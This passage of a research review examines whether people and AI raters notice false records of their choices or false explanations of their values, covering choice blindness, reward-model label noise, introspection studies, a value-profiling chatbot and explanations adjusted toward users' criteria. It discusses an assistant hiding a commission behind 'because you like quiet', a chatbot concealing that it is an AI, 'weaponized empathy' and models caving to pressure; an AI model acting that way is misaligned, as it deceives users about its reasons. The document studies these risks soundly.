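Developers also use language models as raters, and the 2026 project ran a similar test on fifteen of them. Each model chose between responses and explained its choice, then received a message that attributed the opposite choice to it. Acceptance of the false attribution ranged from 0 to 34 percent across the models.

The better results depended on the model being able to check the claim against its earlier reasoning, which was still in the conversation. When that reasoning was removed and only the choice remained, one model's acceptance of the claim rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. That condition is also the fairer comparison with the human raters, who had no notes to look back at. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind today's best, so current figures may differ. The test shows whether a model can keep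 track of what it chose, not whether it knows why it chose it.

Models were even less reliable under pressure. Nearly all gave in when the user described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider. Replacing human raters with models would therefore not guarantee that a wrong record would be challenged.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wrong labels get into ordinary training data even though nobody swaps raters' answers on purpose. Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, found hundreds of responses in the UltraFeedback dataset that had the highest possible score but a harsh written critique. Its staff noticed the problem while browsing examples.

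The last part of the 2026 project trained two small reward models on 160,800 comparisons, with a random share of the labels reversed. The average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong for one model and 33 percent for the other. Yet accuracy, the share of test pairs ranked correctly, fell by only 4.5 percentage points with 30 percent of labels wrong. With half of them wrong, the labels carried no information, and picking whichever of several responses the reward model scored highest worked no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores for the picked responses still rose as the number of responses to pick from increased.

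*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar robustness. Making a quarter of the training labels arbitrary lowered a reward model's score on a standard benchmark only from 0.843 to 0.804. Random errors tend to cancel out, so the reward model still learns roughly the right order. If the swaps that raters miss are mostly near ties, they should do even less harm. But a developer who watches only accuracy could easily overlook many wrong labels, and errors don't cancel out if they are all biased in the same direction.

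The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them reversed. Reward models can also learn such biases from ordinary data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features such as wordiness correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. An AI trained with such a reward model might tell users that it wrote at length because they value thoroughness, when it had learned only that long answers score well.

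### From a wrong record to a wrong value claim

RLHF usually pools the choices of many raters, so its errors mainly affect what an AI assumes about people in general. An assistant that learns from one person has far fewer choices to learn from, so each mistake has a larger effect. If the flat-hunter accidentally selects a flat above a bar over one on a quiet street, the assistant might give more weight to nightlife, recommend another flat in the centre, and explain that it did so "because you like to be near the action".

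This claim would pass a counterfactual test, since the weight on nightlife did drive the recommendation. The assistant would be sincere, as far as a machine can be, but wrong about the user. The user could recognize this error without seeing inside the assistant, unlike the commission in the earlier example. But if the assistant adds "you chose the flat above the bar in March", the user is in much the same position as the raters, because they have a false record of their own choice and cannot see the alternative.

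A language model can readily find principles that fit choices nobody made. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a model propose reasons for each recorded choice in a set of comparisons, then kept the principles that best predicted those choices. In one test, they reversed every label in a set of comparisons that had favoured truthful, helpful and polite responses. A model following the resulting principles reproduced 84 percent of the reversed labels, but none when simply asked for the better response. When they reversed real human comparisons, the principles raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels from 27 to 66 percent.

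Reversing every label is an extreme case. If only a few scattered labels are wrong, the filtering step should discard most of the principles derived from them, because those principles would predict the other choices badly. Filtering is less effective when few choices are recorded or the errors are systematic.

A claim can still be wrong when the record is accurate, because a single choice fits many different sets of weights, as with the flats. To address this, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have the model state its guesses after each choice so that the person can correct them.

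They tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. For the dilemmas, letting people keep or delete the model's statements made its predictions of their other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate. For films, the same kind of editing did not improve the predictions, but people still preferred the profile that used their edits to one based on their choices alone. They may have liked seeing their own corrections reflected in the profile, but their preference was not evidence that it predicted their choices better.

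## How well people know what drove their own choices

Letting people correct an AI's statements about them helps only if they know their own priorities. Psychologists have argued for decades about how well people know what drives their choices, and much of the argument goes back to a study in which people chose among stockings laid out in a row.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

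Their other experiments had similar results. Students who had memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were later twice as likely to give a related answer, such as Tide when asked to name a detergent. Nearly all of them remembered the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. People also made the opposite mistake. When a power saw ran in the hall outside a film screening, 55 percent of viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but it had no detectable effect.

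Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this view, people asked for a cause pick a plausible one, much as they would when explaining someone else's behaviour, so outsiders should do just as well. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague had women read a job application in which five facts varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women's reports of how each fact had affected their view of the applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects. The guesses of people who had never seen the application, and were asked only how such facts would affect them, correlated at 0.98. Neither group's answers correlated much with the actual effects on how much the women liked the applicant, or how sympathetic or flexible they thought she was.

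If this is right, someone who confirms that quiet matters most to them is making an educated guess. But Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. They had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And where a factor was only one of several causes, people could have been right that something else mattered more.

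### Were the shoppers wrong?

Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that the shoppers may even have given the right reason. People usually look along a row from left to right. A shopper might compare each pair with the one before and switch to the newer pair unless its quality seems worse. When the stockings are identical, this rule leads to the rightmost pair, and a shopper who says "quality" is describing the rule correctly. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be strange to say the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

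This argument shows that the shoppers' reason could be true, but not that it was complete. If the same pair had been on the far left, the shopper would probably have chosen a different pair, so position changed the decision in the sense used for the flats. The shoppers knew what they were looking for, but not how the layout of the table affected which pair seemed to have it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, offers another defense of introspection. It argues that the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding, and that the stockings experiment tests only whether people know what caused that process. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't much help someone checking a claim about which value drove a decision, because that is a claim about causes.

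Newell and Shanks go further, concluding that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. In a commentary on their article, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness weaken much of the evidence, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much there is. The idea that outsiders can explain a person's judgements just as well has less support, because people in later experiments explained their own judgements better than observers could.

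Nisbett and Wilson (1977) noted an exception to the finding that people have little insight into what drove their choices. Researchers had asked stockbrokers and clinical psychologists how much weight they gave each piece of information, then compared the answers with weights estimated from their judgements. Almost all of these studies found at least some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to professional training in how to weigh the evidence. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus statistical importance weights*, also compared stated and estimated weights, and saw their results as strong evidence that people are aware of their own thinking.

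### A hundred choices between homes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with ordinary people and ordinary choices. Its five studies included 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, participants made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table of nine attributes. Two of the three used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

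Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from not at all to completely. The researchers separately estimated the weights that best explained each person's 100 choices, and correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
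|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Excluding people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Participants who described their choice method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the participants in the studies of homes, and 15 percent in the study of films, based their choices on a single attribute. They could score a perfect 1 by naming that attribute, and most did. Excluding these participants lowered the averages only slightly, so the high scores did not depend on these easy cases.

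The correlation can be high even when someone is wrong about their top priority. Suppose the flat-hunter chooses from listings with nine attributes, and gives a weight of 0.5 to quiet, 0.3 to affordability, 0.2 to commute and zero to the other six. If they report 0.3 for quiet and 0.5 for affordability but get the rest right, the correlation is still 0.85, mostly because they correctly report the six attributes they ignore.

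The results for each person's top three attributes are therefore more relevant to a claim such as "quiet matters most to you". The flat-hunter's correlation for the top three would be only 0.14. The averages of 0.71 and 0.80 for homes suggest few people were as confused as the flat-hunter about their main priorities. The 0.42 for films is less reassuring. Good films often have both a good plot and good dialogue, so it may be hard for people or a statistical model to tell which of the two mattered.

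All of these figures treat the model's estimated weights as the truth, so a person who disagreed with the model was counted as wrong. Morris and colleagues found that the model recovered the weights of simulated choosers almost perfectly, but real people may be less consistent. Someone who changed their mind halfway through, or who cared about traffic only when the home was small, would seem to know less about themselves than they did. The researchers therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

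### Methods, observers and experts

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The researchers looked for three common shortcuts: using a single attribute, giving every attribute that counts the same weight, and considering which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. Combinations of these shortcuts, plus weighing everything in full, made six possible methods. Between 35 and 47 percent of participants described their method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance.

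Users might struggle to judge claims about how they make trade-offs. If an assistant says "I picked the quietest flat because you always put quiet first", a user who weighs quiet against price may agree because they know quiet matters a lot to them. They may not notice that the assistant has described a simpler rule than the one they use.

In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues showed each new participant all 100 choices made by an earlier participant. These observers earned a bonus for working out the chooser's weights accurately. The choosers had no such bonus, but their correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that observers would do equally well.

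Participants may have been accurate without observing their own thinking. Someone may have known for years that they hate small homes, for example, and simply reported that. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested checking for this by asking people for their weights before they make any choices, but Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. They doubt that old knowledge explains the whole advantage, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. For a user checking an AI's claim about which of their values drove a decision, a reliable memory of their own tastes would work as well as introspection.

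The results surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts were much better at predicting how many people would correctly describe their own decision method, guessing 36 percent on average.

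Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not explain most of this variation. Questionnaires on how well people felt they understood themselves did not predict who would be accurate. A user who feels sure of their priorities could therefore be at either end of the range.

Making 100 choices in a row may also be unnatural. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, argue that so many choices tire people and push them towards simple strategies, which may be easier to report. Their own method needs only about 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes. Fatigue can't fully explain the results of Morris and colleagues, because the film study also had 100 choices and far fewer people in it relied on a single attribute. Cash and Oppenheimer also found that people who knew their weights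 better tended to be happier with what they chose. Their example is a car buyer who tells the salesman that off-road driving is the priority, when fuel economy matters more, and ends up with a Jeep that costs $100 to fill.

### Knowing the weights but missing the influence

The stocking and home results can be reconciled, because people can be good at saying which listed features mattered to them and still be unaware of how the layout affected their choices. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real influences were easy to bring to mind and plausible as causes. The attributes in a table meet both conditions, but position meets neither. Morris and colleagues also limited the effect of position by randomizing which home appeared on which side and excluding anyone who chose the same side more than 80 percent of the time.

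Choice blindness is also compatible with good self-knowledge because it concerns a single choice or answer, which may leave only a faint memory. Someone can forget which of two similar flats they clicked on and still know that they care about quiet. Participants in the studies of homes faced the same trade-offs repeatedly, and each attribute had a name that made it easier to remember.

The tasks also differed. Morris and colleagues asked people to state how much weight they gave each factor, while participants in the choice-blindness experiments had to object to an answer they were shown. Those who missed a change could sometimes still recall roughly what they had said. Users are also shown a ready-made answer when an assistant tells them which of their values drove a decision. They might do better if they wrote down their priorities before reading the assistant's reason, because they would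 then have something to compare it with.

### When people want help with email

People's stated priorities can also differ from the ones their choices reveal. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. Each person saw 15 pairs of emails and chose which one in each pair they would rather have an AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine.

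Effort was the best predictor of people's choices, with a correlation of 0.60 across the 16 emails, while urgency had no overall effect. But when people ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first. A rule that weighted the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7 percent of the choices, compared with 58.9 percent for a rule that weighted them equally and 61.3 percent for a rule based on the choices themselves.

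Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Urgency and effort were nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. Urgency may also have mattered to individuals but canceled out in the average, if some wanted help with urgent emails and others insisted on writing those themselves. The ranking question asked how important each factor was to whether an email was worth drafting, but people may have answered it about email in general. The rule based on choices also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same choices it was used to predict.

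The contrast with the studies of homes still makes sense, because participants there read the attributes in a labelled table, whereas here they had to infer effort from a description of the task. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of what influences them when attributes are less explicit, as they are in most real decisions.

Pride may also affect the reasons people give for their choices. Lai and colleagues suggest that people would rather say they need help with a deadline than admit they want to avoid hard work. This could lead users to accept a false claim about their values or reject a true one. Someone who wanted to escape a tedious report might accept "I drafted this because you're short of time" and reject "I drafted this because you dislike this kind of work", even if the second reason was the true one.

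### What self-knowledge lets a user check

On this evidence, many people know their priorities well enough to notice when an assistant gets them badly wrong, at least for familiar choices with clear attributes. Someone who picks homes almost entirely by size would probably notice if an assistant said they cared most about the kitchen. They are less likely to notice if the assistant swaps two nearly equal priorities or incorrectly describes how they choose.

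Broader values, such as security and independence, are probably harder to check. The participants reported weights for things like traffic and kitchens. People don't have to choose between independence and security 100 times in an afternoon, so they get less practice at seeing how those values affect a particular choice, though they may have firmer views about them from having lived with them for longer. They may also be more inclined to give the answer that reflects well on them.

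Even perfect self-knowledge covers only the user's own weights, so it would not expose the commission that decided the flat-hunter's recommendation.

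## A chatbot that showed people a profile of their values

The experiments so far mostly concerned opinions, tastes and small decisions. In *AI and My Values*, published in January 2026, Yun, Su and Wang had an AI infer people's values from a month of small talk, then showed each person the result. The AI didn't say which value had driven any of its own decisions, so the study is evidence about whether people recognize their values, and only indirectly about whether they would notice a misreported reason for a decision.

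For about 24 days, twenty people texted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had instructions to act as a close friend and never identify itself as an AI. They sent it an average of 159 messages each, on subjects such as work, family, video games and dinner. They also filled in Schwartz's values questionnaire. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then used each person's chats to answer the same 57 questions as if it were that person, giving a score, a reason and a confidence level for each. Participants judged the results in a long interview.

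Schwartz's 19 values cover most of what people say they live by. Three are about independence and novelty: forming your own ideas, making your own decisions, and seeking excitement. Five are about pleasure and status: enjoyment, achievement, power over people, wealth, and "face" (protecting your public image). Six are about order and restraint: personal safety, the security of society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, and humility. The last five are caring for people close to you, being dependable, justice, tolerance, and protecting nature.

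Each questionnaire item describes a person, such as someone who finds it important to be wealthy, and asks how similar the respondent is, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The score for a value is the respondent's average rating on its three items minus their average across all 57. Someone who averages 5.0 on personal safety and 4.2 overall scores +0.8 on personal safety. The subtraction corrects for people who give high ratings to everything and makes the profile show priorities, which is also what a statement like "quiet matters most to you" is meant to describe.

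### Answers from an opposite self

Before they saw any value scores, participants judged how well an AI could speak for them. They read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions and rated each answer on the same six-point scale. Everyone got the same two questions, one about wealth and the responsibilities of the wealthy and one about whether a thriving society depends more on community or on individual freedom. Each participant had written the other three, as questions they would ask a possible new friend.

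| What the AI based its answer on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| A random set of values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

On participants' own questions, the gap between the chat-based and opposite answers was about two standard deviations, or a d′ of roughly 2, compared with 1.35 for the altered answers on the Argentine website. The answers based on questionnaire scores did nearly as well as the chat-based ones, although the AI had only 19 numbers to work from. Other researchers have built advisers on a similar questionnaire.

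However, some of the participants' own questions had little to do with values. Two people would ask a new friend what they did for fun, and another would ask for their personality type. An answer that mentions the right hobby will sound like the participant whatever values it expresses. On the two shared questions, which were about values, the gap was a little under two points. The opposite answer about community had an average rating of 3.10, roughly "a little like me".

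Participants may also have recognized the opposite answers by their style. In one published example, the chat-based answer opens with "Hmm, that's a tough one", while the opposite answer contains "I would posit". Yun, Su and Wang let participants rate stance and style together because people in the pilot study had naturally done so. An assistant that misreported a user's values would write in its usual style, so the user wouldn't have this clue.

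A few participants didn't reject the opposite view. One gave the top rating to both the chat-based answer and its opposite, explaining that the two didn't contradict each other. People hold many values at once, so they can find something to agree with on both sides of a question. This makes it harder for them to check a claim about their values by whether they recognize themselves in it.

Participants found the random values harder to reject than the opposite ones. On their own questions, the d′ between answers based on random values and the chat-based ones was only about 0.8. Some participants gave the random-value answers middling scores because they were pleasant, or general enough to suit anyone. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a related tendency, the personal validation effect, in which people rate vague descriptions of their personality as accurate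 and personal, even when these would fit many others. Flattery may strengthen this effect. In an April 2026 paper listed on Microsoft's *human computer interaction* page, Pat Pataranutaporn and three colleagues found that positive AI responses biased people's judgements of how valid and personalized fictitious predictions were.

### Choosing between two charts

Participants then compared radar charts, which plot all 19 values around a circle. The researchers made an inverted version of each chart by reversing every score, so that +2 became −2. Without knowing which chart was which, participants chose between their questionnaire chart and its inverse, then between the AI's chart and its inverse, and finally between their questionnaire chart and the AI's. The published result is for the final comparison, in which 15 of the 20 participants preferred their questionnaire chart and five preferred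 the AI's.

With only 20 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. Participants probably did better than guessing, but perhaps not by much, even though one of the charts came from their own answers. Choosing the AI's chart wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a questionnaire can also give an inaccurate picture of someone's values.

The AI's scores matched participants' own exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. On average, about 21 of each person's 57 scores were off by two points or more. Guesses made without knowing anything about the person would often come within one point too. Two dice land within one of each other 44 percent of the time, and always guessing 5 would come within a point of anyone who answered 4, 5 or 6.

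The study also reports weighted kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the value of forming one's own ideas, 75 percent of the AI's scores were within one point of the participant's, but kappa was only 0.01. Most participants probably rated this value highly, so a high score would have been close for almost anyone. Agreement was highest for humility, with a kappa of 0.48. Still, the AI's scores roughly matched the overall pattern of people's profiles, with a correlation of about 0.58.

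### The country that should be secure and stable

After choosing between the charts, participants could read the AI's reason for every score. One item described a person who thinks it is important for their country to be secure and stable. A doctoral student in educational technology had rated this 5, and the AI had given it 2. The AI's reason, written as if by the student, was that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats. When he read the reason, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

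Yun, Su and Wang treat this as a clear example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. The AI had counted the participant's silence as a lack of concern, and in their view its fluent explanation led him to doubt his own answer. The silence was weak evidence, because he had sent only 70 messages, the fewest of anyone in the study, and few people tell a friend over text that they hope their country stays stable. Schwartz notes that people are seldom conscious of how their values affect them, so the participant could value stability without thinking about it. The AI was also especially poor at scoring how much people valued the security of society, with a kappa of 0.08.

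He may instead have agreed only that he rarely thinks about national security, which is compatible with a rating of 5. Or the 5 may have been a hasty answer that he was right to reconsider. Another participant found the same item hard to answer because wanting a "secure and stable" country sounded like a political position. The student still preferred his questionnaire chart to the AI's.

If he did give way, he did so over a gap of three points on a six-point scale, which is a large error. He was also the participant who had given top marks to an answer and its opposite, so he may have been unusually easy to persuade. But the AI's reason was persuasive partly because it was true that he didn't think about national security. The mistake was to infer from this that he didn't care about it. The line about quiet is also true, which makes it more persuasive.

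Other participants reconsidered too. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) look back on the same interviews and report that some participants found the AI's reasons so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot. Several noticed this as it happened. The researchers don't give a count, so it's unclear how common such changes were.

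### Reasons that people could check

Other participants rejected the AI's scores once they saw the evidence. One man had rated being wealthy at 5, but the AI gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab for lunch. He laughed and called the connection "super forced". A woman had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist, and the AI rated avoiding shame as extremely important to her, with 95 percent confidence. She had rated it 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. The AI had mistaken private embarrassment for concern about her public image.

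In both cases the AI cited something the person had said, so they could judge whether it supported the conclusion. The AI based the student's score on something he hadn't said, so he had no such evidence to check. This may be why he was easier to persuade, although three cases are too few to establish that. Scores based on what someone hadn't said didn't always persuade people, either. Another man had given caring for nature the top score and the AI gave it 2, but he stood by his answer and said the AI should have connected it with his interest in meditation.

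Some people had good reason to change their minds. One woman saw from the AI's answers that she had misread several questions about leadership, and said it was probably her fault. Another participant realized that he had misunderstood some questions too. Both could confirm this by rereading the questions, without trusting the AI's opinion of them. A Korean participant said that people from her country tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that she would give stronger answers if she took the questionnaire again. Her case is harder to judge, because she could have been correcting a habit or adjusting her answers to match the AI's.

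A right score didn't guarantee a good reason, either. For the item about a secure and stable country, the AI gave another participant a 5, the same as his own rating. It explained the score by citing his interest in strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it had reached a fair conclusion from things he would have considered unrelated. But his agreement confirms only the score, because a model can write a convincing explanation linking someone's hobbies to their values whether or not that reasoning produced the score.

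### How often people side with the AI

A study of communication style gives a better idea of how often people defer to an AI's description of them. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), an AI rated 20 employees of a large organization on traits such as humour and talkativeness, using 90 days of their meeting transcripts and messages. The employees had already rated themselves on the same 92 items. They then saw both sets of ratings side by side, with the AI's reasons and quotations from their conversations.

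In 215 of 411 reviews of individual traits, a person's own rating differed from the AI's and the person reached a clear decision about it. People kept their own rating in 142 of these (66 percent), chose one between the two in 42 (20 percent), and adopted the AI's in 31 (14 percent). The counts are approximate, because the researchers inferred each decision from what people said while thinking aloud. The traits also concerned style, and people may defend their values more firmly than their opinion of how talkative they are in meetings.

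Some people changed their ratings on a trait that the AI judged poorly. On a five-point scale, it rated employees' communication as 1.4 points more structured than they did, and its ranking of them on this trait bore little relation to their self-ratings. One employee, after reading the AI's examples, decided "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself", and another wanted to raise their own score. They may have underrated themselves, but the AI generally overrated desirable traits, so they may instead have accepted a flattering rating supported by quotations.

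The AI in this study also treated a lack of examples of a trait, such as anger, as evidence that the trait was absent. It rated employees accordingly, and they tended to agree. That inference was better supported than the one about national security, because 90 days of work conversations without an outburst is some evidence about a person's temper. It was also more flattering, so it was easy to agree with.

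Changing how people see themselves can also change what they do. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on technology and the self, describes chatbots that encouraged people to reflect on their health. The chatbots made users more confident, but users also overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and put off seeking medical help.

### What the interviews could not measure

Yun, Su and Wang stress that they studied how accurate the AI seemed to people, not how accurate it was. The questionnaire is only a reference point, since people can misread items or describe the person they would like to be. Participants disagreed about whether to trust the questionnaire or Day's profile. Some thought the questionnaire oversimplified their views, while others pointed out that Day had seen only one side of them.

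The sample was small and far from typical. Participants were in their twenties (average age 23). The researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks, so some may have been polite about a system built by people they knew. Many were also starting degrees or careers or moving between countries, which may have left them less settled in their values and more open to someone else's account of those values.

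The study included no deliberately false scores, so it can't show how often people would notice one. It also couldn't distinguish people who gave way because the AI was right from those who gave way because it was persuasive. To test this, researchers could alter some of the AI's scores at random, have it write equally fluent reasons for all of them, and compare how often people accept the real and altered scores. If the rates were the same, people's acceptance would depend entirely on the reasons. Newer models would probably infer values more accurately, but they could also write better reasons for the altered scores.

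### Weaponized empathy

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun, Su and Wang warn that this trust could leave people open to "weaponized empathy", their term for a design in which an AI's responses sound caring and understanding but serve to steer people or extract information from them. They argue that an AI can mirror someone's values perfectly and still act against that person's interests. The assistant that cited quiet to sell the flat with the highest commission is an example.

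The interviews did not test this warning about what such systems could do. But the researchers point out that participants could read the AI's reasoning for every score and still had no way to assess whether it served their interests or a hidden goal, which applies directly to misreported values. Seventy percent of participants said they did not feel uneasy seeing an AI analyse their conversations, but 17 of the 20 were concerned about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

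Day is a mild example of a chatbot with a hidden goal. At the start of each session, a second model drew up a strategy for the conversation, with insights about the user and goals for Day to pursue. In a companion study by Yun and colleagues, 11 of the 22 participants described Day as having its own agenda. The study had no version of Day without a strategy, so we can't tell how many of the 11 detected the strategy and how many would have said the same about a chatbot that was only making conversation.

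Yun, Su and Wang propose making wrong explanations less persuasive by adding friction, meaning features that slow people down and give them something to argue with. An AI could ask what the user thinks before giving its own view, give reasons against its conclusion as well as for it, show how uncertain it is, and link each claim to the messages it is based on. In the later paper, Yun and colleagues suggest letting users inspect the AI's reasoning on demand, because revealing everything by default put some participants off. However, this helps only users who already have some reason to be suspicious.

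Other experiments have tested whether friction works, but this study already had several of the proposed features. Participants recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's, and the interface showed both scores together with the AI's confidence and reasoning. The doctoral student could see his own score of 5 when he agreed with the AI's reason for a score of 2.

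## Explanations rewritten to match the user's own criteria

The people who read Day's reasons were judging a description of themselves. Testing whether people notice a false reason for a decision requires keeping the decision the same and changing only the reason. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) reports the closest known experiment to this. The experiment kept an AI's predictions the same and moved its stated criteria closer to each reader's own.

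They did this by blending two sets of criteria:

v(α) = α·v(user) + (1 − α)·v(AI)

Each v lists how much every factor counts, and α sets how far the explanation moves towards the user. At α = 0 the explanation gives the AI's real criteria, and at α = 1 it gives the user's instead. In the example of the flats, the user's weight for quiet is 0.5 and the assistant's is 0.1. An α of 0.75 would therefore give quiet a stated weight of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. Doing the same for every factor gives these stated weights:

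| α | Quiet | Affordability | Commute | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The assistant recommends flat A in every row, mainly because of the commission. At α = 0.25 the explanation understates commission but still ranks it first. At 0.5 it ranks quiet and commission equally, and at 0.75 it ranks quiet first and commission last. If the assistant named only the top factor in its explanation, it would switch from commission to "because quiet matters most to you" as α passed 0.5, with no change in how it chose.

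Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and α is one way to vary it. How false the explanation becomes also depends on how much the user's criteria differ from the AI's. A user whose criteria are already close to the AI's would see nearly the same explanation at every level of α.

### More agreement on income and dating

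The experiment had 167 participants and three prediction tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want a second date. Participants first made decisions without the AI, and the researchers used these to estimate each person's criteria. In each of the 50 main trials, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and gave a final answer. Each person saw ten explanations at each of the five levels of α, and the researchers did not tell them about the adjustment.

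On the income task, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often at α = 0.75 and above than when it gave its real criteria. On the dating task, agreement rose at those levels and also at 0.25. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that a very small adjustment can be enough when the judgement is subjective. But they list no such increase at 0.5, and it would be odd for a small adjustment to work better than a medium one, so the result at 0.25 may be partly due to chance.

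Adjusted explanations made no significant difference to agreement on the reoffending task, possibly because people were more careful with a decision that could affect someone's freedom. They still reported more trust and satisfaction, most clearly at 0.75 and above.

Yang and colleagues report that adjusted explanations also made people more alike in how easily the AI swayed them. This suggests that whatever had made some participants more resistant mattered less once the AI appeared to share their criteria.

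It's reasonable to give more weight to advice from someone who seems to have considered the right things. AI explanations often carry information about how a model behaves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* classed only about 7 percent of explanations from leading models as highly misleading, and about 15 percent from two small ones. An explanation counted as highly misleading if it led every one of several other models to mispredict what the first model would do. The participants were relying on a cue that is usually informative, but the researchers had made it uninformative.

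### Influence measured, detection not

Yang and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI, how they rated it on qualities such as trust and understandability, and what they thought of the adjustment once they knew about it. They did not measure whether people noticed the adjustment on their own, so there is no detection rate or d′ to compare with the choice-blindness experiments.

Agreement with the AI's prediction doesn't show whether users detected the misreporting, because someone could doubt the explanation and still accept the prediction because it looked right, or believe the explanation and reject the prediction. The trust ratings are slightly more informative. People who realized that the AI was repeating their own criteria would be unlikely to trust it more, so most participants in the reoffending task probably didn't realize. A minority could still have noticed without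 pulling down the average.

Participants had a possible clue that ordinary users would lack. Because α varied between trials, the same AI sometimes stressed its own criteria and sometimes the participant's. A commercial assistant could keep α at 1 and always sound consistent.

When the researchers revealed the adjustment, 71.8 percent of participants found it unacceptable for decisions about reoffending. For these decisions, 95.2 percent said disclosure was necessary and 64.7 percent said it should be mandatory. Participants were more willing to accept adjusted explanations about dating, though they still expected to be told. The adjustment changed their decisions about dating, where they objected to it least, but not about reoffending, where they objected most.

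### Personal reasons for a ranking fixed in advance

The criteria in these tasks were mostly cues for predicting a fact, such as a person's job when guessing their income. They were not values such as security or independence. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied something closer to claims about a person's values. They asked 240 people in the United States who had invested in shares to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The researchers deliberately chose companies that were all reasonable choices, and participants' first rankings covered all six possible orders.

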